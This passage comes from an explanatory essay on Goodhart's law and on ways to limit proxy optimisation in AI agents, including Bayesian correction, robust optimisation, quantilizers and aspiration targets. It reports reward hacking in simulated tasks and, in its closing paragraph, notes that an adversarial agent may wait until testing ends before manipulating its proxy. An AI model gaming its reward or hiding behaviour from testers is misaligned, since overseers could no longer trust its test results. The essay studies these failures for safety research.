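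Armstrong argues that people usually know more than this, because they expect extreme optimisation of a proxy to do harm. Suppose a factory's true goal is to make nails, but its proxy counts straight pieces of metal. If errors were symmetric, the true goal would be just as likely to be twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want. If the agent also knows that maximising the proxy would be worse than some default policy, it can rule out at least half of the possible errors. The remaining errors no longer average zero, so the agent has a reason to do something other than maximise U.

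Readers pointed out that an agent may learn little about other policies from finding out that the best-looking policy is worse than the default. Suppose the default policy has a proxy value of 0, the best-looking policy has 10, and a very different policy has 9.9. The agent learns that the policy with 10 is worse than the default. If the errors on the other two policies are unrelated, it has learned nothing about the policy with 9.9, so it chooses that one.

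Another reader describes an agent whose true utility is *x* + 2*y*, but whose proxy is only *x*. At first *x* is 2 and *y* is 10, so true utility is 22. If *x* and *y* share a pool of 20 units, the agent can use the 8 spare units to raise *x* to 10, which raises true utility to 30. After that, each extra unit of *x* takes one from *y*, and true utility falls to 20 by the time *x* reaches 20. With a pool of 12 units, any increase in *x* would lower true utility, and with an unlimited pool, none would. The agent therefore can't work out when to stop just from knowing that Goodhart's law exists.

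### When no hypothesis is true

Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning removes the regressional form of Goodhart's law, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The proof that the chosen option is, on average, no worse than its posterior mean works only if the prior is right. Demski thinks that even realizability, the weaker assumption that at least one hypothesis is true, is too much to expect.

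Bayesian reasoning may not remove the loss if the agent's hypotheses exclude the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 32, which gives the agent odds of hundreds of thousands to one in favour of one hypothesis. Later flips can completely reverse its opinion, which never settles however many flips it sees. It will therefore sometimes pay almost 0.6 for a bet on heads that is worth 0.5, and at other times sell the same bet for little more than 0.4.

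Demski and Garrabrant explain that one guarantee survives. Let π_i be the prior probability of hypothesis *i*, and P_i(e) the probability it gives to the evidence *e*. The agent's own probability for the evidence, Q(e), is the sum of π_i P_i(e) over all its hypotheses, so it is at least as large as any single term. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln P_i(e) - \ln Q(e) \le \ln\frac{1}{\pi_i}.$$

With equal prior probabilities on the two coin hypotheses, the agent's total logarithmic score is never more than ln 2, or 0.69, below that of the better one, however many flips it sees. But both hypotheses are wrong, so even the better one's score may be poor. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that without realizability, an agent's probabilities may not be calibrated, and its estimates of quantities it can't observe may be bad. They add that the known guarantees about actions, as opposed to predictions,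 still assume realizability, even for AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior covers every computable environment.

An agent often can't observe true utility, and then even unlimited data on the proxy may not correct a bad prior. Suppose proxy values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4. True utility could have a variance of 3 and the error a variance of 1, or the reverse. The distribution of proxy values is the same in both cases, so no amount of proxy data can distinguish them. But an option with a proxy value of 2 is worth 1.5 on average in the first case and 0.5 in the second. If the alternative is an option known to be worth 1, choosing wrongly loses the agent 0.5 on average in either case.

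The AI Safety Camp team likewise notes that an agent may have no reliable way to update its beliefs about values once it is in use, so its behaviour depends heavily on the prior its designers gave it. A more optimistic reader of the *AISC team report* argued that Bayesian methods are often useful in practice even with imperfect priors. They suggested choosing cautious priors and proving limits on how large the Goodhart effect can be in realistic conditions.

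### Averaging over possible goals

Demski also doubts that averaging over several candidate goals solves the problem. If each candidate is slightly wrong, their weighted average is usually slightly wrong too, so it is still a proxy. It may be a better proxy that withstands more optimisation pressure, but he sees no reason to think it would withstand an unlimited amount.

Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.4 to the true goal and a total weight of 0.6 to several wrong ones, and scores every plan from 0 to 1 on each goal. A balanced plan scores 0.55 on every goal. A lopsided plan scores 1 on all the wrong goals and 0 on the true one. The lopsided plan has the higher weighted average, 0.6, so the agent chooses it and obtains no true utility. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* points out that this is possible whenever the true goal has a weight below one half.

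The lopsided plan can still be the right choice. If the agent's evidence supports a probability of only 0.4 for the true goal, the lopsided plan is better, and its regret under the ideal distribution is zero. If the evidence supports 0.5, the balanced plan is better by 0.05. Demski accepts that maximising the average is right if the weights are exactly right. He objects that the weights in a real system would only be "good enough", and that spreading them over many goals doesn't ensure that the true goal receives any consideration.

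Armstrong replied in the comments that the threshold of one half applies only if true utility is roughly proportional to resources. Suppose an agent divides a budget between two goods, only one of which matters, and believes with probability 0.4 that it is that one. If utility is proportional to spending, the agent spends everything on the other good. If utility is instead the square root of the share spent, the agent maximises 0.4√x + 0.6√(1 − x), where *x* is the share spent on the good that matters. The best *x* is 4/13, or 31%, which gives 55% of the attainable true utility. Diminishing returns therefore preserve some true utility, but less of it when the agent gives the true goal a lower probability. With a probability of 0.01, the agent would obtain only 1%.

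Demski agreed that another assumption was needed but was reluctant to make one about resources. He saw more promise in the fact that the candidates with substantial weight all fit the same evidence about what people want, which should make it hard to satisfy some of them while completely failing others. Even this didn't seem enough to him, because the candidates would agree about familiar plans but disagree about unfamiliar ones, and a powerful search might well find the highest average among the unfamiliar plans.

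He illustrated the difficulty with an agent that is equally unsure whether people want paperclips or staples. It could make an object that works as both. But if that object needs more than twice as much material as a paperclip or a staple, the agent expects to do better by making only one of them, at the risk of choosing the wrong one.

Armstrong also agreed that realizability is necessary, but thought he could arrange for it. He defined the goal as the result of a procedure that constructs people's preferences from observations of them, so the right answer is among the candidates by definition, as long as there are enough candidates. He added that the agent needn't foresee every future problem if its goals let it recognise problems as they arise. Demski answered that using so many candidates might be impractical, and that people may not have an exact utility function for any candidate to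 match. They agreed that representing uncertainty reduces the Goodhart effect, but Demski was not convinced by Armstrong's claim that doing it well enough would eliminate the Goodhart problem.

### The second-level effect

The AI Safety Camp team turned Demski's point about mixtures into a more precise one. An agent without the ideal distribution can't calculate h. It uses its estimated distribution Q instead, and maximises

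$$\hat h(a) = E_Q[V(a) \mid U].$$

So ĥ is a proxy for h, just as U was a proxy for V. An agent that searches hard for a high ĥ will tend to find actions for which ĥ is too high. The team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. They still hope that Bayesian reasoning reduces the damage, because ĥ should be closer to h than U is to V. The 2*e* ceiling gives some support to this hope, since an agent's regret is at most twice the largest difference between ĥ and h.

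A partial correction can reduce an agent's disappointment without reducing its regret, as options A and B from the discussion of shrinkage show. The correct posterior means are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B. B's estimate is 3.0, with an error whose standard deviation is 3. If the agent believes that this standard deviation is only 1.5, it shrinks B's estimate to 0.92 and still prefers B. Its disappointment is 0.62, compared with 2.7 for an agent that takes the estimates at face value, but both agents have a regret of 0.5.

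The agent chooses A, and so avoids this loss, as long as it estimates the standard deviation of B's error at more than about 1.66. It can therefore underestimate the true figure by more than 40% and still choose correctly.

Misjudging accuracy can do much more harm. In the team's simulation of safe and unsafe actions, most of the actions with the highest proxy values were unsafe, so an agent that treats all actions alike still suffers the Goodhart effect.

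A similar case with 1,000 actions shows roughly how large the effect is. True values have a standard normal distribution. The errors are also normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for 900 safe actions and 5 for 100 unsafe ones.

| What the agent assumes about errors | Promised | Obtained |
|---|---|---|
| all actions have the same error variance, equal to the true average | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| one action in ten is unsafe, but it can't tell which | 1.6 | 1.6 |
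| it knows which actions are unsafe | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The agent that treats all actions alike almost always picks an unsafe one, because the highest proxy value among the unsafe actions averages 12.8, compared with 3.6 among the safe ones. An agent that knows only that one action in ten is unsafe treats very high proxy values as a sign that an action may be unsafe. It picks an action that is probably safe, with a proxy value of about 2.5, and obtains three times as much utility as the first agent.

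### Do further levels of uncertainty help?

An agent that distrusts its estimated distribution Q could add another level by assigning probabilities to several possible distributions. The AI Safety Camp team suspects that this wouldn't help, because an agent that got those probabilities wrong would face a third-level Goodhart effect, and each further level would have the same problem. The team also argues that Q should already contain everything the agent knows, so if averaging over several distributions improves on Q, the agent must have worked out Q poorly.

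The algebra supports this for an ideal reasoner. Suppose the agent gives a weight w_i to each possible distribution P_i, after taking its evidence into account. The expected utility of an action is then

$$\sum_i w_i\, E_{P_i}[V \mid a] = E_{Q'}[V \mid a], \qquad Q' = \sum_i w_i P_i.$$

So the extra level always reduces to a single distribution, Q′, and can change the agent's choice only if Q′ differs from Q.

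But real agents often work out Q poorly, and then adding another level of uncertainty can help. In the case with 1,000 actions, the agent that assumed equal variances obtained 0.5. If it instead gives each action's error a separate 10% chance of having a standard deviation of 5, it obtains 1.6. This gain depends on the agent being unsure about each action's error separately. If it still assumes that every action has the same error variance, and is unsure only how large that variance is, it shrinks all its estimates by the same average fraction. The action with the highest proxy value then still ranks first, so the agent still obtains 0.5.

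Another level can also help by using evidence that the agent had ignored. In Armstrong's grid example, people first say that they value one unknown object in twelve. After the robot smashes too many things, they revise this to one in nine. When they learn that they keep underestimating, they say one in six and leave it there, although the right answer is one in three. The robot can learn from this history that people correct themselves too little, and use one in three. The team's argument doesn't rule out this kind of improvement, because the robot's earlier estimate didn't include what it learned from the past corrections.

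Wei Dai, a reader of Armstrong's post, asked how the system could learn that its designers were wrong if they were certain that some kind of computation had no value, when it was actually very harmful. Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero, so the system would need a further prior that allowed for the mistake. Armstrong answered that this part of his proposal was still underdeveloped. He also said in the post that people may well have kinds of uncertainty that nobody could include in the system's model, because nobody has thought of them yet.

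### A correction that doesn't change the choice

An agent can follow every step of the Bayesian correction and still choose exactly as if it had taken the proxy at face value. Suppose again that true values have a standard normal distribution and the errors have a standard Cauchy distribution. The agent knows the distribution of true values but assumes that the errors are normal and have the same variance, τ², for every action. Its posterior means are

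$$\hat h(a) = \frac{1}{1+\tau^2}\,U(a).$$

The fraction is positive and the same for every action, so the action with the highest U also has the highest ĥ. Changing τ therefore changes the agent's expectations without changing which action it chooses.

With 1,000 actions, the highest proxy value is typically about 460, and the true value of an action with that proxy value averages about 0.004. The agent might set τ by fitting a normal curve to the middle half of the errors, or by making the variance of the proxy values match the variance it observes. A single value of 460 raises the observed variance above 200.

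| What the agent assumes about errors | Proxy value of its choice | Promised | Obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| no errors | 460 | 460 | 0.004 |
| normal, matched to the middle half | 460 | 144 | 0.004 |
| normal, matched to the observed variance | 460 | at most 2.2 | 0.004 |
| Cauchy | about 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The three agents with the wrong error distribution all have a regret of about 0.75, but their disappointment ranges from 460 down to 2.2 or less. Judging the correction by the drop in disappointment would therefore greatly overstate its benefit. The correction does help when the agent also has an option of known value. The agent that expects at most 2.2 accepts a guaranteed 3, while the agents that expect 144 and 460 turn it down.

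Demski thinks calibrated learning would deal with regressional effects better than Bayesian updating alone. A calibrated learner compares its past estimates with what it obtained and corrects any consistent gap. In his example, a learner finds that options it estimated above 0.99 are worth only 0.5 on average. It lowers those estimates and then prefers options estimated at about 0.989. In the Cauchy example, an agent that kept doing this would gradually move from options with very high proxy values towards those with values near 2.5.

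The correction has this effect only if it changes the order of the options, because a final adjustment that leaves the order unchanged can't alter the choice between them, as Demski notes in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. Such an adjustment can still affect an earlier decision, such as whether to pay to keep a group of options available. For example, an agent that expects 144 from the best of 1,000 actions would pay far too much for access to them.

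Calibration requires the agent to find out the true utility of what it chose, and to survive its early mistakes. It also offers little protection against extreme values that the agent has rarely or never met, which a more powerful search is likely to find. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether any prior can anticipate the problems with a plan that the search selected because it looked good under that same prior. Demski thinks that a more accurate model of the uncertainty justifies more optimisation, but only a limited amount, and that coping with adversaries probably also requires some randomness in the agent's choices.

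## What can an agent do when it cannot trust its own estimates?

An agent that doesn't trust its estimates can shrink them towards a prior, plan over a shorter horizon, or ignore them, like an investor who puts the same amount in every asset. It can also keep the estimates but change how it chooses. In distributionally robust optimisation, it picks the action with the best worst case over a range of plausible distributions. In soft optimisation, it picks from the actions that look good, without always taking the one that looks best.

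### Planning for the worst plausible distribution

A robust agent starts from its estimated distribution, Q, and considers every distribution R within a distance η of it. For each action, it finds the R that gives the lowest expected utility, and then takes the action for which this lowest value is highest:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \; \min_{R:\; D(R,Q)\le\eta} E_R[V \mid a].$$

*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) traces the method to a 1958 paper by Scarf. It describes the method as minimising the worst expected cost, which is equivalent to maximising the worst expected utility because cost is utility with the sign reversed.

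Suppose an agent must choose between a sure 0.5 and a bet that yields 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and it estimates the chance of winning at 0.6. If D is total variation distance and η is 0.05, the chance could be as low as 0.55, so the agent takes the bet. If η is 0.15, the chance could be as low as 0.45, so the agent takes the sure 0.5. Using the wider set raises the agent's expected utility by 0.1 if the true chance is 0.4, but lowers it by 0.2 if the true chance is 0.7.

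If the set of distributions the agent considers includes the ideal distribution P, the chosen action is worth at least its worst-case value over that set. So if the agent builds the set from data in a way that includes P at least 95% of the time, it obtains no less than the worst-case value at least 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe this out-of-sample guarantee. It holds however many actions the agent compares, so the method protects against the optimizer's curse.

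The guarantee limits disappointment, not regret. In the choice above, if P is in the set, an agent that trusts its estimate loses at most η, but a robust agent can lose almost 2η. For example, if η is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.59, the robust agent takes the certain 0.5 because the chance could be as low as 0.49. If the chance is actually 0.69, the agent loses 0.19. In return, the robust agent never gets less than the 0.5 it could have had for certain.

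### The cost of too wide a set

Suppose the agent watches 100 independent plays of the bet. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed fraction of wins exceeds the true chance of winning by more than 0.122 in at most 5% of samples. An agent that wants 95% confidence therefore takes the bet only if it sees at least 63 wins.

If the true chance is 0.6, the robust agent takes the bet only about 30% of the time, and its average regret is 0.07, compared with only 0.003 for an agent that trusts its estimates. If the true chance is 0.4, the robust agent almost never makes a mistake, but this reduces its average regret by only 0.002. So robustness is worthwhile only if the agent cares much more about losing a bet it should have refused than about missing one it should have taken.

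The set can become impractically wide when outcomes have many dimensions. A sample gives all its probability to the values that occurred, and a continuous distribution gives those values a probability of zero, so the total variation distance between them is always 1. If the true distribution is continuous, a set wide enough to include it therefore includes every distribution. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. But Liu and colleagues explain that when outcomes have *d* dimensions, with *d* greater than two, the required radius shrinks no faster than N^(−1/d), where N is the number of observations. With ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about 1,024 times as much data.

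An agent can use a smaller set that probably doesn't include the truth. The worst case is then roughly the average payoff in the data minus a penalty proportional to √η and to how much the payoff varies. The penalty lowers the value of risky options more than that of safe ones. A guarantee is still possible, but it usually requires limiting how complicated the available decisions can be.

For problems with finitely many outcomes, Liu and colleagues prove that a set of probability distributions based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence is as small as possible for a given level of protection. They measure protection by how quickly the chance of overrating any decision falls as data accumulate. With infinitely many outcomes, this set can fail, and they fix this by combining the divergence with another distance, such as the Wasserstein distance.

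All of these results assume independent observations from one fixed distribution. If the world changes after the agent has collected its data, as the Swiss labour market did in the pandemic, the agent can't work out from the sample how wide the set should be, so someone has to judge how large a change is plausible.

### Quantilizers

*Quantilizers* (2016), by Jessica Taylor, proposes another way to limit the damage from wrong estimates. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, B, of reasonably safe actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by estimated utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to its probability under B. The agent imitates B when *q* is 1 and approaches an ordinary maximiser over the actions B can produce as *q* approaches 0.

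The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of *q* under B. If an action falls on the boundary, the quantilizer includes just enough of its probability to make the total exactly *q*. It then divides each included probability by *q* so that they add up to 1, and gives every other action a probability of zero. So the probability S(a) that the quantilizer takes an action a is at most B(a)/q.

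Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative and has an average of C under the base distribution. Then

$$\sum_a S(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a B(a)\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{C}{q}.$$

The agent doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or why. *New paper* (2015), a summary by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the same numbers. Choosing from the top 10% multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% multiplies it by at most 100.

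Suppose the base distribution covers 10,000 equally likely actions, whose estimated utilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The estimates are right except for one action, whose true utility is 100 lower than its estimate. The average overestimate under the base distribution is therefore 0.01. The table shows the worst case, in which this action has the highest estimate.

| Fraction sampled, *q* | Average estimate | Expected cost | True utility |
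|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 | −0.005 |
| 0.0001 (maximiser) | 1.00 | 100 | −99 |

The best fraction *q* here is √(2C), or about 14%. If the average cost C were 100 times smaller, the best fraction would be 10 times smaller. To choose *q* well, the designer therefore needs a fairly good estimate of C, which can be hard to get when disasters are rare. A record of 1,000 ordinary actions would contain no disaster about 90% of the time.

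A quantilizer also does well in the earlier example of a text generator whose hacks, 2% of its outputs, have the highest proxy scores. The top half of outputs by proxy score includes all the hacks, but they make up only 4% of that half. Sampling from it therefore gives an average quality of 0.88, compared with 0.844 from keeping the best of four outputs. Sampling from the top 2% gives only hacks, with an average quality of 0.4.

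*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar bound for an agent that sees false rewards in some states. Suppose at least 1,000 of 10,000 states show a reward of 0.9 or more, and at most 100 readings are false. An agent that picks one of those high-reading states at random gets a correct reading at least 90% of the time, so its expected reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The best possible reward is 1, so the agent's regret is at most 0.19.

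Adding randomness in other ways doesn't give the same protection. An ε-greedy agent acts at random a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the action that looks best. If the best-looking state has a false reward, the agent still goes there most of the time. The paper also shows that soft-max, which gives higher-scoring actions exponentially more probability, has no comparable bound.

### When the quantilizer's guarantee is empty

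The upper bound C/q is useful only if it is lower than the largest possible cost. If costs can't exceed 1 and average 0.05 under the base distribution, the bound is at least 1 when q is 5% or less, so it rules nothing out. The bound is also not useful if ordinary actions often do great harm that is offset by equally great benefits. A quantilizer might keep the harm and lose the benefits, and MIRI lists this kind of base distribution as a case in which quantilizers behave poorly.

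Repeated choices are another weakness. Suppose a harmful pattern is a sequence of ten particular trades, each of which the base distribution makes 10% of the time. The base distribution then produces the whole pattern once in 10 billion sequences. But if each trade has the highest estimate at its step, an agent that picks from the top 10% at every step makes all ten trades every time. The agent can avoid this by ranking whole sequences and picking from the top 10% of those, but then it optimises each trade very little. If the costs of separate steps add up, choosing step by step still keeps the total cost to at most 1/*q* times the base total.

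*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers proxies that can be too low as well as too high. The designer knows only that the proxy is at most *k* too high on average under the base distribution. If the proxy is never too low for any action, quantilizing with a suitable *q* gives the best guarantee of any strategy. The guaranteed true utility is the average proxy value of the sampled actions minus *k/q*.

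If the proxy can underestimate actions by up to *m*, the guarantee falls by a further (1/q − 1)*m*, because underestimates of ordinary actions can offset large overestimates of others when the errors are averaged. With *q* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.05, this reduction is 0.45. If the underestimates can be arbitrarily large, the quantilizer loses its guarantee, and only pure imitation still has one.

The result is different when the designer knows a limit on overestimates but not on underestimates. Carey proves that either imitation or full optimisation then has at least as good a guarantee as any quantilizer in between. For example, if the designer knows that no estimate is more than 0.01 too high, the agent can maximise the proxy and obtain at most 0.01 less utility than the proxy's estimate.

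A quantilizer also never takes an action that has zero probability under its base distribution. This rules out valuable new ideas as well as unfamiliar disasters. A common objection to agents that seek only a good enough result is that they might build a maximiser to get it. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid this if handing control to a maximiser would be a bizarre action under its base distribution.

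To use a quantilizer, designers still have to obtain a trustworthy base distribution and rank enough samples from it. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### How much utility softer choice gives up

Whether an agent does better by optimising less hard depends on the tails of the errors. In the table, the options' true values again have a standard normal distribution, and the independent errors are either standard normal or Cauchy. The rows for fractions apply to a very large number of options, and the last row repeats the earlier results for a maximiser with 1,000 options.

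| Choice | True utility, normal errors | True utility, Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|
| random option | 0 | 0 |
| random option from the top half | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| random option from the top 10% | 1.24 | 0.33 |
| random option from the top 1% | 1.88 | 0.03 |
| highest estimate of 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.006 |

An agent that samples from the top 10% gives up almost half of what it could have obtained if its errors are normally distributed, but obtains more than 50 times as much as the maximiser if they follow a Cauchy distribution. An agent that doesn't know which kind of error it has can't tell from its estimates alone how much it would gain or lose by sampling instead of maximising.

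Quantilizers may also optimise less strongly than their name suggests. The *AISC team report* considers actions that vary along many dimensions, with estimated utility that falls smoothly away from a peak. Almost all actions in the top fraction then have estimated utilities close to the cutoff, because most of the volume of that region lies near its edge. With 100 dimensions and a uniform base distribution, the estimated utility of the average sampled action falls short of the peak by 98% of the largest shortfall the quantilizer allows.

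### Aiming for a set level of utility

An aspiration-based agent tries to reach a target instead of the highest possible value. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the agent's goal is a set of acceptable totals for several criteria. Someone charging a car might want between 30 and 40 units of energy for less than £10. The agent looks for a policy whose expected totals fall within the set, and uses safety and performance criteria to choose among those policies.

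An agent with a single utility function can reach a target exactly by mixing actions. Suppose its actions have estimated values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the target is 0.6. It could choose between the 0.3 and 0.9 actions with equal probability, or take the 0.5 action three-quarters of the time and the 0.9 action the rest. If its designers consider high estimates suspicious, they can make it prefer the second mixture, which uses the 0.9 action half as often.

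A target protects the agent only if actions with moderate estimates are more reliable than those with high ones. If every estimate is equally accurate, aiming lower gives up utility. With the Cauchy errors above, aiming for an estimate of about 2.5 does better than any choice in the table, but the agent can't find this target without knowing the error distribution.

A quantilizer doesn't exclude the actions with the highest estimates, because its guarantee has to hold whichever actions carry the hidden cost. Removing those actions would lower the average estimate without reducing the worst-case cost.

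Targets can work better when the agent sees the true utility of what it does. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between bets and learns whether each one wins. The agent scores each bet by subtracting the target from the bet's observed win rate and multiplying the result by the number of times it has tried the bet. It then plays the bet with the highest score. Playing a bet that does better than the target raises its score, so the agent stays with it, while a bet that does worse loses points until the agent switches to another.

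Suppose two bets win with chances of 0.4 and 0.6. With a target of 0.5, the agent eventually always plays the better bet, and its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it plays. If the target is 0.3, both bets are good enough, so it may settle on the worse one and lose 0.2 per play forever. If the target is 0.7, neither is good enough, so it keeps switching, playing the worse bet about a quarter of the time and losing 0.05 per play on average. To avoid continuing regret, someone must set the target between the two chances without knowing either of them.

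### Why not correct the beliefs instead?

The main objection to soft optimisation is that an agent with the right beliefs would never need it. The expected utility of choosing at random is an average of the expected utilities of the possible actions, so it can't be higher than the best of them. If a softer choice does better, the agent's stated probabilities were not its real beliefs. It should include its doubts in those probabilities and then maximise.

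In the example with 10,000 actions, suppose the agent has good evidence that the disastrous action is among the 100 with the highest estimates. It can then take the action ranked 101st, which is worth 0.99, while the best quantilizer guarantees only 0.86. If the disastrous action is equally likely to be any of the 10,000, the agent obtains 0.99 on average by taking the one with the highest estimate. The quantilizer does better only if actions with high estimates are more likely to be disastrous and the agent doesn't know it.

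Defenders of soft optimisation reply that the agent may be unable to make this correction, because it needs the probability of an error for every action, including actions unlike any that people have tried. The AI Safety Camp team points out that the best-looking actions are usually far from those the designers have data on, so the agent has to rely on its prior for them. The team's best guess is that this prior would have to contain everything the designers know about where the proxy might fail. The team considers even rules such as "don't kill people" an extreme form of this knowledge. Even with the right prior, the updating may be too hard to compute.

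The reply is stronger for designers than for the agent itself. A designer who can't write down the full error distribution may still be able to estimate the average harm from ordinary actions, and a quantilizer needs much less information than a complete prior. If the designer knows only that average, any fixed choice in the example could be the disaster, but a random choice from the top 14% is a disaster at most about once in 1,400 times. When the agent has reliable information about where the errors are, however, it loses utility by using soft optimisation instead of that information.

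Robust optimisation faces the same objection. An agent that has a probability for each distribution in its set could use those probabilities to average the distributions, then maximise expected utility. Planning for the worst case makes sense when the agent has no good basis for those probabilities, or when the decision maker particularly wants to avoid a bad result.

### Tests of softer choice

When the AI Safety Camp team published its report in June 2023, it was still working on an empirical comparison between soft optimisation and maximising expected utility with estimated beliefs. The most direct test is an earlier one by Carey, who compared quantilizers with imitation and with reinforcement learning in three simulated tasks. In each, the proxy reward left out something important:

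- In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. The reinforcement learner stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. The reinforcement learner leaned over and fell.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game score. The reinforcement learner trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely, which the designer wanted it to avoid.

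The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, of which there were 901, 3,835 and 380 respectively. They did better than the reinforcement learners on true reward in all three tasks. But compared with imitating all the demonstrations, they did substantially better only in Hopper, when they used the top 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

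The quantilizer was not the best performer in Video Pinball, the only task in which the theory gave it a guarantee. Carey notes that the proof ignores some sources of error in the real systems, which have only a sample from the base distribution and learn to imitate the selected demonstrations imperfectly. A smaller *q* also leaves fewer demonstrations to learn from. The results are averages over only five runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

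In simulations of a household budget, the benefit of choosing a plan below the top-ranked one depends on the size of the errors. The agent ranks 1,000 random spending plans using estimated weights for each good. When a typical error multiplies or divides a weight by about 2.7, the plan with the highest estimate is also the best choice on average. When a typical error is a factor of about 20, true utility rises with the estimate up to about the 95th percentile and falls sharply among the top 50 plans, so the agent does better with a plan at the 95th percentile than with the one it ranks highest. An agent that knew how large the errors were could correct for them and would not need to stop at the 95th percentile.

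*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures this kind of decline by raising the optimisation pressure on a wrong reward function, the proxy, step by step and recording how much true reward the agent loses. The measure is above zero only if the proxy and the true reward rise together at first and then move in opposite directions. A positive value therefore means that stopping earlier would have been better, but choosing when to stop still requires some information about the true reward.

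A theoretical result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has the same limitation. The paper proves that a sufficiently capable agent that fully optimises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, however little information designers can provide, some proxy improves on the starting performance if the agent stays close enough to a random choice among the starting policies, provided that some of those policies are better than others. This second result shows that a helpful combination of proxy and constraint exists, but does not show that designers can recognise it.

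Tests under weak optimisation may also miss the most serious failures. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four forms of Goodhart's law tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. An adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating the proxy, so good test results are weak evidence that the agent's choices will remain safe afterwards.
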